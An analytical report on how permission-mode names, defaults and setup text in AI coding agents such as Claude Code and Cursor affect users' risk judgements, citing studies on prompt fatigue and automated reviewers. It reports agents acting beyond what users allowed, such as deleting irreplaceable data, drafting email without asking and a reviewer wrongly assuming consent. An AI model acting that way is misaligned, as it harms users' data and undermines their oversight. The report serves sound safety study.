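# How the names, defaults and setup text of AI agents' autonomy settings affect users' perception of risk

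## Autonomy settings and what it means to judge their risk well

An AI agent takes actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands on a computer, editing files or sending messages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of software developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Agents for email, travel and shopping are spreading too. An agent can do damage that a chatbot cannot, because its mistakes take effect without a person carrying them out.

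Most products therefore let the user choose an autonomy setting, or permission mode, that determines what the agent may do without asking first. These modes have names such as "auto mode", "Run Everything", "Full access" and "Turbo". One mode is the default, and a setup screen may recommend one. When choosing, the user may have only the name and a line or two of text to base the choice on.

### One task, run twice

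Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a project folder by deleting old build files, duplicates and anything else nobody needs. In the first run, the agent stops before every change and shows an approval prompt, which lets the user allow or refuse the action. The agent first asks to delete a subfolder called "build". The user knows that the next build will recreate it and clicks Allow. The agent then asks to run dedupe.py, a script it has just written. The user has not read the script but thinks it sounds useful, and clicks Allow again. Finally, the agent asks to delete "old_data", a subfolder that holds the only copy of last year's survey answers, and the user refuses.

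In the second run, the prompts are off. The agent takes the same steps in under a minute and reports that the folder is tidy, but the survey answers are gone.

The prompts saved the data, but they helped the user judge the risk at only two of the three steps. At the dedupe.py step, the user approved a file name without seeing which files the script would delete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, describes a real prompt of this kind. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), which removes the prompts, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Such reports show how things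 go wrong but not how often, because sessions that end well are rarely reported.

Prompts also differ considerably between products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts them by features that include what the user approves (a command, a set of file changes, a whole plan), how much information the prompt shows and which answers it offers (at minimum, allow or deny). Many products also have an allowlist of actions that run without a prompt, while all other actions still need the user's approval.

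### What the agent can reach, and who checks it

Turning the prompts off changed who checked the agent's actions, but not what those actions could affect. If the agent could open every file on the laptop, a wrong path in dedupe.py might also have emptied the photo library in either run.

Reach covers the files, networks and accounts an agent can use. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and it might confine them to the project folder. Accounts have to be considered separately, because an agent whose commands cannot open files outside that folder may still be able to send email from a connected mailbox. Checking refers to who reviews an action before it runs. This may be the user, an automated reviewer (a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place), or nobody, as in a bypass mode, where actions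 run with almost no prompts and no automated reviewer, whatever the product calls the mode.

Companies make this distinction in their own documentation. Anthropic explains that in its coding agent, Claude Code, permission modes control whether the agent asks, while the sandbox limits what an action can reach. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a guide called *Run Modes* with a table that lists the sandbox and the reviewing model in separate columns. But mode names are only a word or two long, and they tend to combine the two questions. The modes and products in the grid below are invented.

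| Who checks an action before it runs | Reach: the project folder only | Reach: all files, the network and signed-in accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "Guided" | "Guided Plus" |
| An automated reviewer | "Auto" (product A) | "Auto" (product B) |
| Nobody | "Auto" (product C) | "Auto" (product D) |

All four products use "Auto" accurately, since the agent does proceed without the user, but they differ in how well they protect against the faulty dedupe.py. In product A, the reviewer may stop the script, and if the reviewer misses it, the sandbox still protects everything outside the folder. In product B, the reviewer is the only protection. In product C, the user loses the project folder but keeps the photos. In product D, the user loses both.

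The four products have no fixed order of risk. Products A and D sit at the ends, but B and C can change places depending on what is in the user's folder. Suppose each product has 100 users, each with one faulty script that wipes whatever it can reach, and that losing everything outside the folder means losing 200 hours of work. Product B's reviewer stops 90 of the scripts, but each of the other 10 destroys the folder and everything else on the computer. Product C lets all 100 through, and each destroys only the folder. If the folder has a copy on a server and takes an hour to restore, the users of B lose 2,010 hours in total and the users of C lose 100. If the folder holds 1,000 hours of work and has no copy, the totals are 12,000 and 100,000. The order flips when losing the folder means about 22 hours of work. Even a complete description of a mode therefore leaves part of the judgement to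 the user, because only the user knows what is in the folder.

A label can also be wrong about who approves an agent's actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. When they tried the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot, it created an email draft without asking them, and they concluded that an automated reviewer sometimes decides in the user's place without telling them. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who picked that setting had reason to think that only they were answering the prompts.

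### Labels, defaults, setup text and framing

A label is the name of a mode as the user sees it, along with any icon or colour attached to it. The default is the mode that applies if the user chooses nothing. Setup text, also called onboarding copy, is what a product says about its modes at first run or when it proposes a change. Any of these can steer a user, which is not a fault in itself, since a recommendation may be right. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not make if they were informed and free to choose.

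Framing means presenting the same facts in different words or with different emphasis. For example, "works without interruptions" and "acts without review" can both be true of the same mode. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the sure option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% of 152 respondents preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When a second group of 155 saw the same outcome described as 400 deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

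Later research has continued to find this effect. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, puts its size at about d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries with a similar figure. An old objection is that the two versions leave out different information: the first omits the 400 who die, and the second omits the 200 who live. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this objection on 1,697 US adults with four problems of this type. With the usual wording, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the text described gains and 47.5% when it described losses. When the text stated both halves of every outcome, the gap shrank by more than half but remained, with figures of 25.0% and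 34.9%.

That is encouraging for anyone who writes setup text, but choosing an agent's mode is very different from the disease problem. Kühberger separates framing by equivalent wording, as in the 1981 experiment, from framing by emphasis, which stresses one side of a matter and omits others. Mode names mostly frame by emphasis. "Turbo" conveys speed but not who checks the agent, and a user who chooses differently after learning this is responding sensibly to new information. The evidence is also weaker for persuasive messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting. Kühberger reports early meta-analyses of these with effects of about d = 0.10. The 1981 result shows that wording alone can change a choice, but we can't use it to estimate how much the name of a permission mode will change one.

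### Calibration is different from caution

Risk perception is a user's judgement of how likely and how severe harm is. Calibration is how closely that judgement and the user's caution match the actual risk. A well-calibrated user worries little about an agent in a sandbox with a backup, but a lot about the same agent with access to a bank account. This distinction predates AI agents. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, starts from the problem that people fail to rely on automation appropriately. They can rely on it too little as well as too much.

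Counting approvals will not reveal calibration. Imagine three users who each answer the same 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous.

| User | Prompts approved | Dangerous actions refused, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 970 | 9 | 21 |
| Ben | 970 | 0 | 30 |
| Carla | 500 | 5 | 495 |

Ana and Ben both approve 97% of prompts, so a company that looked only at its logs could not tell them apart. But Ana lets one dangerous action through, while Ben lets through all ten. Ben's 30 refusals are no better than chance, since someone who refused 30 prompts at random would miss every dangerous one about 74% of the time. Carla is by far the most cautious of the three and catches five dangerous actions, but only by refusing half of all prompts.

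Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, quantifies the difference. It separates sensitivity (the ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones) from bias (a general readiness to refuse). Sensitivity is d′ = z(share of dangerous actions refused) − z(share of harmless actions refused), where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For Ana that is z(0.90) − z(0.021), or about 3.3. For Carla both shares are one half, so d′ is zero. Ben's share of exactly zero needs a small correction before the formula works. A warning that led Ben to respond as Carla does would have made Ben more careful but no better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

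A frightening name can similarly reduce use of a mode without changing the share of users who take a serious risk with it. Suppose that 1,000 people use an agent, 400 on throwaway machines with nothing valuable inside and 600 on their own laptops with email signed in. Under a neutral name, half of each group turns on the bypass mode: 200 people on throwaway machines and 300 on laptops. The company renames it "Danger mode", which makes everyone nervous, and the numbers fall to 100 and 150. Laptop users still make up 60% of those using the mode. Now suppose the new name had instead been "No checks, disposable machines only", and 200 people on throwaway machines and 50 on laptops had turned it on. The laptop share would have been 20%. Total use falls from 500 to 250 under either new name, so someone who measured only that drop would rate the two names equally good.

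The scary name still halved the number of laptops at risk, and where the harm is irreversible, a company may want that whether or not users judge the risk well. A less obvious drawback is that the people it drove off go back to answering prompts. If repetition has dulled their attention to prompts (habituation), they may have exchanged a mode with no checks for one with nominal checks. Tversky and Kahneman noticed the gap between the feeling of risk and the actual hazard when they discussed insurance, which they thought people buy partly to protect against worry itself. They wrote that "worry can be manipulated by the labeling of outcomes".

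The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people who worry about agents' risks do not necessarily review actions carefully before approving them. Of the 203 developers surveyed, most were very or extremely concerned about excessive permissions (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). Those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents were more likely to say that they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). This association held after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Greater concern was associated with some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving text to the agent, but not with any of the safeguards in the survey. The data are self-reported and from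 one point in time, and hearing of an incident is different from reading an alarming label, but the findings still give reason to doubt designs that rely on alarm alone.

### What studies measure

Stated risk is the easiest measure to collect. A researcher asks users how likely they think harm is and how bad it would be. But wording can change what people say more than what they do. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on the framing of food in which positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on intentions (d = 0.05). Ratings of control have a similar weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage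 points fewer of those seven than participants who answered a prompt for every action. Both groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between them.

Comprehension questions have right answers, but questions about how risky a setting feels seldom do. Every cell of the grid supplies a comprehension question, such as "In this mode, can the agent delete a file outside the project folder without asking you?" *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It found that people understand an agent mostly through what they can see and review, and are less sure about its use of data and its activity behind the scenes. Reach and automated review are largely hidden from users, so users can learn the most from wording about those. However, passing the quiz does not make anyone read the next prompt.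 Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look, close to the 67% among the rest.

Companies can log which mode millions of users end up in. This is real behaviour, but it is hard to interpret because a user may have weighed the options, accepted the default, or grown tired of the prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and the same may be true of switching to a mode with fewer prompts. A researcher also has to know the user's situation before calling the choice good or bad, as the example of throwaway machines and laptops shows.

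Counting the dangerous actions that users block comes closest to measuring calibration, provided that the harmless actions they allow are counted too. Yan reports both the share of excess actions blocked and the share of necessary actions completed, because a user who blocked everything would look safe on the first figure alone. With a prompt for every action, participants completed 94.1% of the necessary actions and approved 40.3% of the excess ones. These figures depend on what counts as excess, which Yan judged by the assigned task. Under that rule, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight was excess, although 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed it and may well have wanted it; only 7 allowed a public post about the trip. Excess actions were also frequent in Yan's simulated day, making up more than a third of the total, while Ana and Ben met one dangerous action in a hundred.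 People who so rarely find anything have less reason to keep looking, so a catch rate from a short experiment probably overstates how well users supervise agents in ordinary use.

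## Claude Code: from "dangerously skip permissions" to auto mode by default

Claude Code works in a terminal, in code editors such as VS Code and in a desktop app. It can edit files and run commands with the same access as its user. Since 2025 Anthropic has changed the names of the permission modes, the default mode for new sessions and the text that invites users to switch. It has also published figures on how people use the modes, so the wording can be compared with some data on behaviour.

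### From a warning to a default

Claude Code's bluntest name for an autonomy setting is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a flag (an option typed after the program's name) that turns off nearly all prompts and checks. The same mode has a milder name, "bypass permissions", in settings files and the status bar, so a user can turn it on without typing "dangerously".

Anthropic's own advice has sometimes softened the warning in the flag's name. Its 2025 guide, *Claude Code*, introduced the flag under the heading "Safe YOLO mode" and said it worked well for chores such as fixing lint errors (small faults that a checking program finds in code). The next paragraph warned of data loss, system corruption and data theft, and advised users to use the flag in a container (an isolated, disposable environment) without internet access. The container justified the word "safe", but someone who skimmed the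 headings would have thought the flag itself was safe, the opposite of what its name conveys.

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks actions and blocks those that look destructive. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a "safer long-running alternative" to the "dangerously skip permissions" flag, which runs actions without any checks. The company still recommended isolated environments for auto mode.

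Anthropic then renamed the mode with prompts from "default" to "Manual" in a release between 29 June and 3 July, according to its weekly digests. The release note gives no reason, but the mode would soon stop being the default. On 7 August Anthropic announced, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. A version released after mid-September extended this to every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-data law. On 22 October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Settings files still use the old name, so a user who writes "default" there gets Manual rather than auto mode.

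The name "Default" didn't indicate whether users would see prompts, although it did imply that Anthropic thought the mode suitable for most people. "Manual" makes it clear that the user does the work, but also makes that work sound laborious. The desktop app used to call this mode "Ask permissions". Anthropic made a similar change in its browser extension, where "Ask before acting" became "Manually approve" and "Act without asking" became "Skip all approvals". The old names described whether the agent asks the user before acting, while the new ones present approval as a chore the user can do or skip. Both pairs are accurate, so the change is an example of framing by emphasis. The explanation under "Skip all approvals" says plainly that nothing checks the agent's actions automatically.

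### What the labels leave out

The table below gives the labels in the terminal version, with the symbol that appears beside each in the status bar.

| Label | Symbol | What runs at once | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Pause sign | Reading files | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Double arrow | Reading, edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user decides |
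| Plan | Pause sign | Reading, and commands that the automated reviewer approves | Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Double arrow | Reading, and most edits in the working folder | The automated reviewer allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | Double arrow | Reading, and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Double arrow | Almost everything | A prompt appears for a few, such as deleting the home folder |

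The "Accept edits" mode approves commands that delete, move and copy files inside the working folder, as well as edits, although its name sounds like permission only to change text. The summary table in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the commands for creating, moving and copying, followed by "etc.". The deletion command, rm, appeared only in the longer description of the mode.

The user whose agent wanted to delete the survey answers in "old_data" caught the mistake at a permission prompt. With Accept edits on, the deletion would have gone through without that prompt, because the subfolder is inside the working folder. The agent would still have had to ask before running dedupe.py, a request the user could not judge. In auto mode, the deletion would have gone to the reviewer, whose default rules block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The reviewer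 might still have missed it, but for this job Accept edits gives weaker protection than auto mode, even though its name sounds more modest.

The name "Manual" overstates how much some users review. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% had rules that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which have much the same effect. For those users, dedupe.py would run in Manual mode without review. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and sends the script to the reviewer, so switching from "Manual" to "Auto" can add a check for nearly half of these users.

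"Don't ask" is the easiest label to misread. In this mode, Claude Code refuses every action that would otherwise have produced a prompt, although the name sounds like an instruction to get on with the job. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines in which the user has listed the permitted actions beforehand. Approval prompts have also offered a button that includes the words "don't ask again", but clicking it allows similar commands to run in future, which is the opposite of what the mode does. The mode is hard to enter by accident because it exists only in the terminal version and never appears when the user cycles through modes with the keyboard.

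Another setting can also make a label inaccurate. In "plan" mode, the agent normally cannot edit anything until the user approves its plan. If the user started a terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code still instructs the agent not to edit while planning, but does not block any edits it attempts. The status bar shows "plan mode on" in both cases.

Claude Code had already used "auto" for a different setting. The 2025 guide used "auto-accept mode" for what is now called Accept edits, which has no automated reviewer. The desktop app called that setting "Auto accept edits", as Anthropic notes, and VS Code calls it "Edit automatically" and lists it in the same menu as "Auto". A user who learned the word in 2025 could reasonably assume that auto mode accepts everything. The browser extension's full name for auto mode, "Automatically approve", encourages the same reading, although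 the reviewer also blocks actions. None of these names indicates that auto mode also pushes the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, such as "Do you still need old_data?"

Even the word "dangerously" was imprecise, because bypass mode still prompted users before a few catastrophic deletions, such as wiping the home folder. Anthropic later added a setting that removes this prompt too and named it CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

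### Symbols, notices and an offer inside the prompt

The status-bar symbols roughly show whether the agent stops to wait for the user, but not who checks its actions. The double arrow, familiar as the fast-forward sign, appears beside Auto, where a second model reviews actions, and beside Bypass permissions, where nothing does. It also appears beside Don't ask, which may be the most restrictive of the six modes. Users have to read the mode's name to tell these three apart.

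Claude Code introduces its two low-prompt modes differently. The first time a session starts in auto mode by default, the terminal shows a notice once, at the top, with a link to the documentation. In VS Code, the notice is a card that stays until the user dismisses it. Neither notice requires a decision. Bypass mode opens with a dialog that asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks, and Claude Code closes if the user declines. The stricter introduction suits bypass mode's greater risk, but acceptance normally carries over to later sessions, so a user who accepted the dialog for work in a container may not see it again when turning on bypass mode on a laptop full of personal files.

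Users who had already chosen another starting mode keep it, though on some plans they see a one-time prompt with the option to change to auto. Since late August, approval prompts for shell commands in the Manual and Accept edits modes have also included the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

This offer appears when people are most likely to want fewer prompts. It is not a dark pattern, since a user who knew all the facts might well accept it and can reverse the choice with a keystroke. Its weakness is that one click both approves the command on the screen and changes the rules for the rest of the session. A user may have good reason to let the reviewer handle future decisions but be unsure about the current command, which this option approves without the reviewer's judgment. An option to switch modes and let the reviewer judge the pending command would separate the two decisions.

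### Does "dangerously" deter anyone?

The usage figures are weak evidence that the word "dangerously" deters hardly anyone. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second figure is little help because it combines an option with an alarming name and a button with a reassuring one. It includes both people who once clicked the button for a harmless test command and people who have worked without prompts for a year.

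The first figure counts sessions, and heavy users run more of them. If 10% of users started every session in bypass mode and ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for 25% of all sessions (0.3 out of 1.2). The figure could also mean that a quarter of users always use bypass mode, or that most users use it now and then.

A larger obstacle is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody knows what share of sessions would start in this mode if the flag were called --skip-permissions. If the answer is 50%, the word "dangerously" halves the mode's use, and if it is 25%, the word has no effect. Permission prompts, meanwhile, push users towards bypassing the checks, whatever the bypass mode is called. Gusto, a company that Anthropic cites as a customer, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was driving its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

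Some of these users are also doing what the warning advises. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for containers and similar isolated environments, and its figures do not show how many of the sessions ran in one. Without that number, it is unclear whether the name and the text around it kept users from running the mode in riskier places, such as laptops with email signed in. Users also differ in how often they type "dangerously". Someone who saves the command under a short nickname types it once, and someone who sets the mode in a settings file may never type it.

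A few experts have read the warning and rejected it. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, the engineer Jim Fisher writes that engineers who don't use the flag make him more nervous than those who do. He argues that people who start out reading the prompts soon approve one plausible step after another, such as letting the agent write a script and then run it. His objection is about how approval prompts affect attention, so a stronger adjective in the flag's name would not answer it.

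Anthropic could settle the matter with a fairly inexpensive experiment. It could randomly assign new users one of two names for the same mode, then record how many turn it on and whether they do so in an isolated environment. Detecting a drop from 25% to 20% in the share of users who turn it on would take about 1,100 people per name, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Recording the environment is as important as recording the count, as the invented "Danger mode" example showed.

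### The test with 1,053 people

The strongest published evidence for making auto mode the default comes from a study of how badly people review approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

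The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
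| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the testers' figure is about two percentage points. The bottom rows show that if a tester had also checked every command, the tester and the reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the reviewer stopped alone, and 110 would have passed both.

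Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this decline, and research on browser warnings gives independent reason to expect it. But Anthropic does not report whether the swap was timed at random, and people who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt more often than people who read each one. Some of the decline could therefore reflect who was still answering prompts by then, rather than a change within each person.

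The study has no published figure for how often testers refused harmless commands, so it does not measure sensitivity directly. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their d′ would be z(0.136) − z(0.03), or about 0.8, compared with 3.3 for the imaginary Ana. For the reviewer, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that 0.4% of actions were wrongly blocked in 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which would give a d′ of about 3.9. These rates come from different people and tasks, and from an earlier version of the reviewer. But even if the true values were quite different, the gap would not be due to the reviewer refusing more of everything.

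The test may still have made people look worse at this than they are. Testers who approve a destructive command in somebody else's practice project have nothing to lose, whereas on their own laptops it would threaten their work. They may also assume that the study's organisers have made the environment safe. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the 13.6% caught by these testers may not match the share that users catch in everyday use.

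Anthropic supports the result with usage data showing that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since the imaginary Ana and Ben shared it, but the contrast with plans shows that users of the same product do reject proposals when the text describes something they can evaluate. However, people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different feature or a simpler design, so the 39% is not evidence that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

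### Weighing the new default

Anthropic makes a strong case for auto mode when the comparison is with what people do when prompts interrupt them all day. It also analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the severity of any harm and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this analysis covers real behaviour on real projects. But users had chosen their own modes, and both figures are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flag more trivial events in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode prevents no harm.

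The comparison is different for a careful user. In its engineering post, Anthropic reported testing the reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. These cases were subtler than the swapped prompts, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Often the reviewer recognised that an action was destructive but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who were using the dangerous flag, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand. It said the mode was meant for the first group and for tasks where careful review is not worth the effort.

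The change of default mostly affects users who had never chosen a mode, who went from Manual to auto. Someone who types the dangerous flag still gets bypass mode, because the flag overrides the default, and someone who chose bypass mode in a settings file keeps it after saying no to a single question. Some of the users who were moved to auto would eventually have turned to bypass mode, and the new default may have reached them before they did. For the rest, the benefit depends on how well they were reviewing prompts before. The case for the new default therefore relies heavily on the study of 1,053 testers. It matters that Anthropic commissioned that study, because the company gains commercially when agents work for longer without interruption. In the same announcement, it reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes.

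Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of coding agents, responded in a post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agreed with Anthropic's main point, that asking people to click OK every few steps will not keep them safe. But he pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the reviewer let through and asked for more independent confirmation of the wider security results. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools they could do harm with, instead of relying on better checking.

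Anthropic has relaxed its advice on limiting the agent's reach. When it launched auto mode in March, it recommended isolated environments. *Choose a permission mode* later listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an additional layer of defence. The reviewer had improved by then, so the change may be justified. But a user who starts in auto mode by default now has an automated reviewer and, unless they set up isolation themselves, no limit on what an action the reviewer misses can affect, as with product B in the earlier grid.

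Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. To follow that advice, users have to notice that a task has become sensitive, remember that the session is in auto mode, and switch to Manual before the agent acts. A one-time notice with a link does little to prepare users for this, particularly those who never chose the mode.

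None of Anthropic's published tests measured whether users understand what "auto" means. The tester study recorded clicks on prompts, and the session analysis recorded harm. A short quiz would show whether users know that a second model reviews most shell commands, that it skips routine edits in the working folder, and that auto mode does not by itself isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. Users who think "auto" means "approve everything" will worry too much and may go back to prompts they no longer read, while those who think it means "safe" may leave the agent running on a production database. The study of 1,053 people could have produced the same results whichever belief its participants held.

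## Cursor: from "YOLO mode" to a pre-ticked box

The code editor Cursor also gave its autonomous mode a name that signalled danger, "YOLO mode", and later dropped it, though the name was a joke rather than a warning like Claude Code's. Cursor has changed its menu of modes several times since. In mid-2026 it began moving existing users to a new mode through a pre-ticked box in the approval prompt. Users objected on Cursor's public forum and staff replied, so there is a public record of what the company intended and how some users understood the box.

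### From a joke to a menu

Cursor (2024) introduced "Yolo Mode" on 17 December 2024 with one line in its release notes saying that the agent could now run terminal commands automatically. Version 0.46 extended the mode to MCP tools, which connect an agent to outside services such as databases (Cursor, *0.46.x · Changelog*). The mode had more limits than its name implies. The agent stopped after 25 actions and waited for the user to tell it to continue, and users could list commands that still needed confirmation.

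By June 2025 Cursor had dropped the name "YOLO mode". When a user asked for the setting in *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?*, a staff member answered that it was now "auto-run mode". Users kept using the old name. In *How to use/enable YOLO Mode?*, someone who had seen others "throw around the word" asked how to turn it on. The first reply gave the name as "auto apply", and a second corrected this to "Auto-run". The person asking also wanted Cursor to accept all edits automatically, which is separate from running commands.

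The menu then changed every few months.

| Date | Options |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Yolo Mode, on or off |
| September 2025 | Ask every time; Use Allowlist; Run Everything |
| Late 2025 | Ask Every Time; Auto-Run in Sandbox; Run Everything (Unsandboxed) |
| Spring 2026 | Ask Every Time; Run in Sandbox; Run Everything |
| From 29 May 2026 | Auto-review; Allowlist; Run Everything |

In late 2025, two of the three labels gave users some idea of what the agent could access as well as when it would ask for approval. None of the current labels covers both. But that earlier version also moved the allowlist behind a setting called "Legacy Terminal Tool", and users in *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?* complained that they had to choose between approving every routine test by hand and letting the agent do anything.

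"Ask Every Time" was wrong in two ways, although it looks like the clearest label in the table. In *Hierarchy of auto-run permissions is unclear*, a user reported that Cursor stopped asking about a tool once they had allowlisted it from a prompt, although the menu still read "Ask every time". In April 2026 Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* that the agent edited files without asking under the same setting. Staff replied that the name "Auto-Run" implies control over all of the agent's actions, but that the setting covered only terminal commands and MCP tools. The user then posted the setting's description, which mentioned "file writes", and staff agreed the complaint was valid. Cursor withdrew the option for new users in May 2026 and told them to use an empty allowlist instead. This gives the same behaviour, but few people who want a mode that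 always asks would think to look under "Allowlist".

### What a joking name may convey

"YOLO" stands for "you only live once", which people usually say just before doing something reckless, so the name conveys danger. One participant in the forum thread *YOLO Mode is Amazing!* understood it that way, writing that the mode would be "less YOLO, as in less risky" if it had to pass a test before finishing.

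The name may also make the risk attractive. The participant who opened the thread acknowledged "an element of danger" and said that this made the mode "even more exciting to use". Another participant gave the agent administrator rights on a new server, and a third left it working overnight. The software company JetBrains has a similar setting called "Brave mode". A support reply in *Disallow dangerous command in AI plugin* advises users to keep it off, although the name implies that turning it on is brave.

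Saying "YOLO mode" can also show that someone knows the slang of heavy agent users, a group newcomers may want to join. This could explain why people kept using the word after Cursor renamed the mode. Security researchers use it too, as in the title of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, still accepts "yolo" as an older name for a mode it now calls "autonomous".

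"Auto-run" drops both the bravado of "YOLO mode" and its suggestion of danger. It sounds like a convenience, such as automatic saving, and gives no hint that a command might do damage or that nobody will check it first. Users who see "YOLO mode" may know about the risk and enjoy taking it, while users who see "Auto-run" may not realize there is one. Neither name helps users see that the setting is riskier on a laptop signed in to their email than on a throwaway machine.

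This interpretation rests only on the wording and a handful of posts. Enthusiasts write most of the posts in a thread called "YOLO Mode is Amazing!", and they might have been just as excited about a mode called "auto-run". The two-name experiment suggested for Claude Code's flag would test the effect of the name here too, if researchers also asked users what could go wrong.

### The three modes of 2026

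Cursor describes Auto-review as the "safest useful setup for most people" and has made it the recommended default. The table compares what each mode does with what its name suggests.

| Label | What runs without a prompt | What the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Actions on the allowlist, shell commands that can run in the sandbox, and anything else the automated reviewer allows | A reviewer looks at every action |
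| Allowlist | Actions on the list and, if the user has turned on the sandbox, supported shell commands inside it | Only actions on the list run |
| Run Everything | Every action, with no sandbox and no reviewer | Every action runs |

"Run Everything" is the most accurate of the three names. It describes what this bypass mode does, but not what the agent can access. Separate protections, such as one against deleting files, can still trigger a prompt.

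The name "Auto-review" overstates how much is reviewed. The user in the earlier example approved the script dedupe.py without reading it. The script needs only the project folder, so it can run in the sandbox, where commands skip the reviewer. The sandbox prevents a faulty script from changing files elsewhere on the computer, but nothing has checked what the script will do to the project. The reviewer would check dedupe.py only if it needed more access, such as permission to write outside the folder. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's account of building the feature, that only a small share of actions reach the reviewer.

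This can be a sensible design, because a sandbox doesn't make mistakes of judgement. But a user who takes the name literally will expect the wrong protection and may trust the mode with a folder that has no backup, where it protects them least. The sandbox's default settings also let the agent read files outside the project without asking. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added an option to restrict this.

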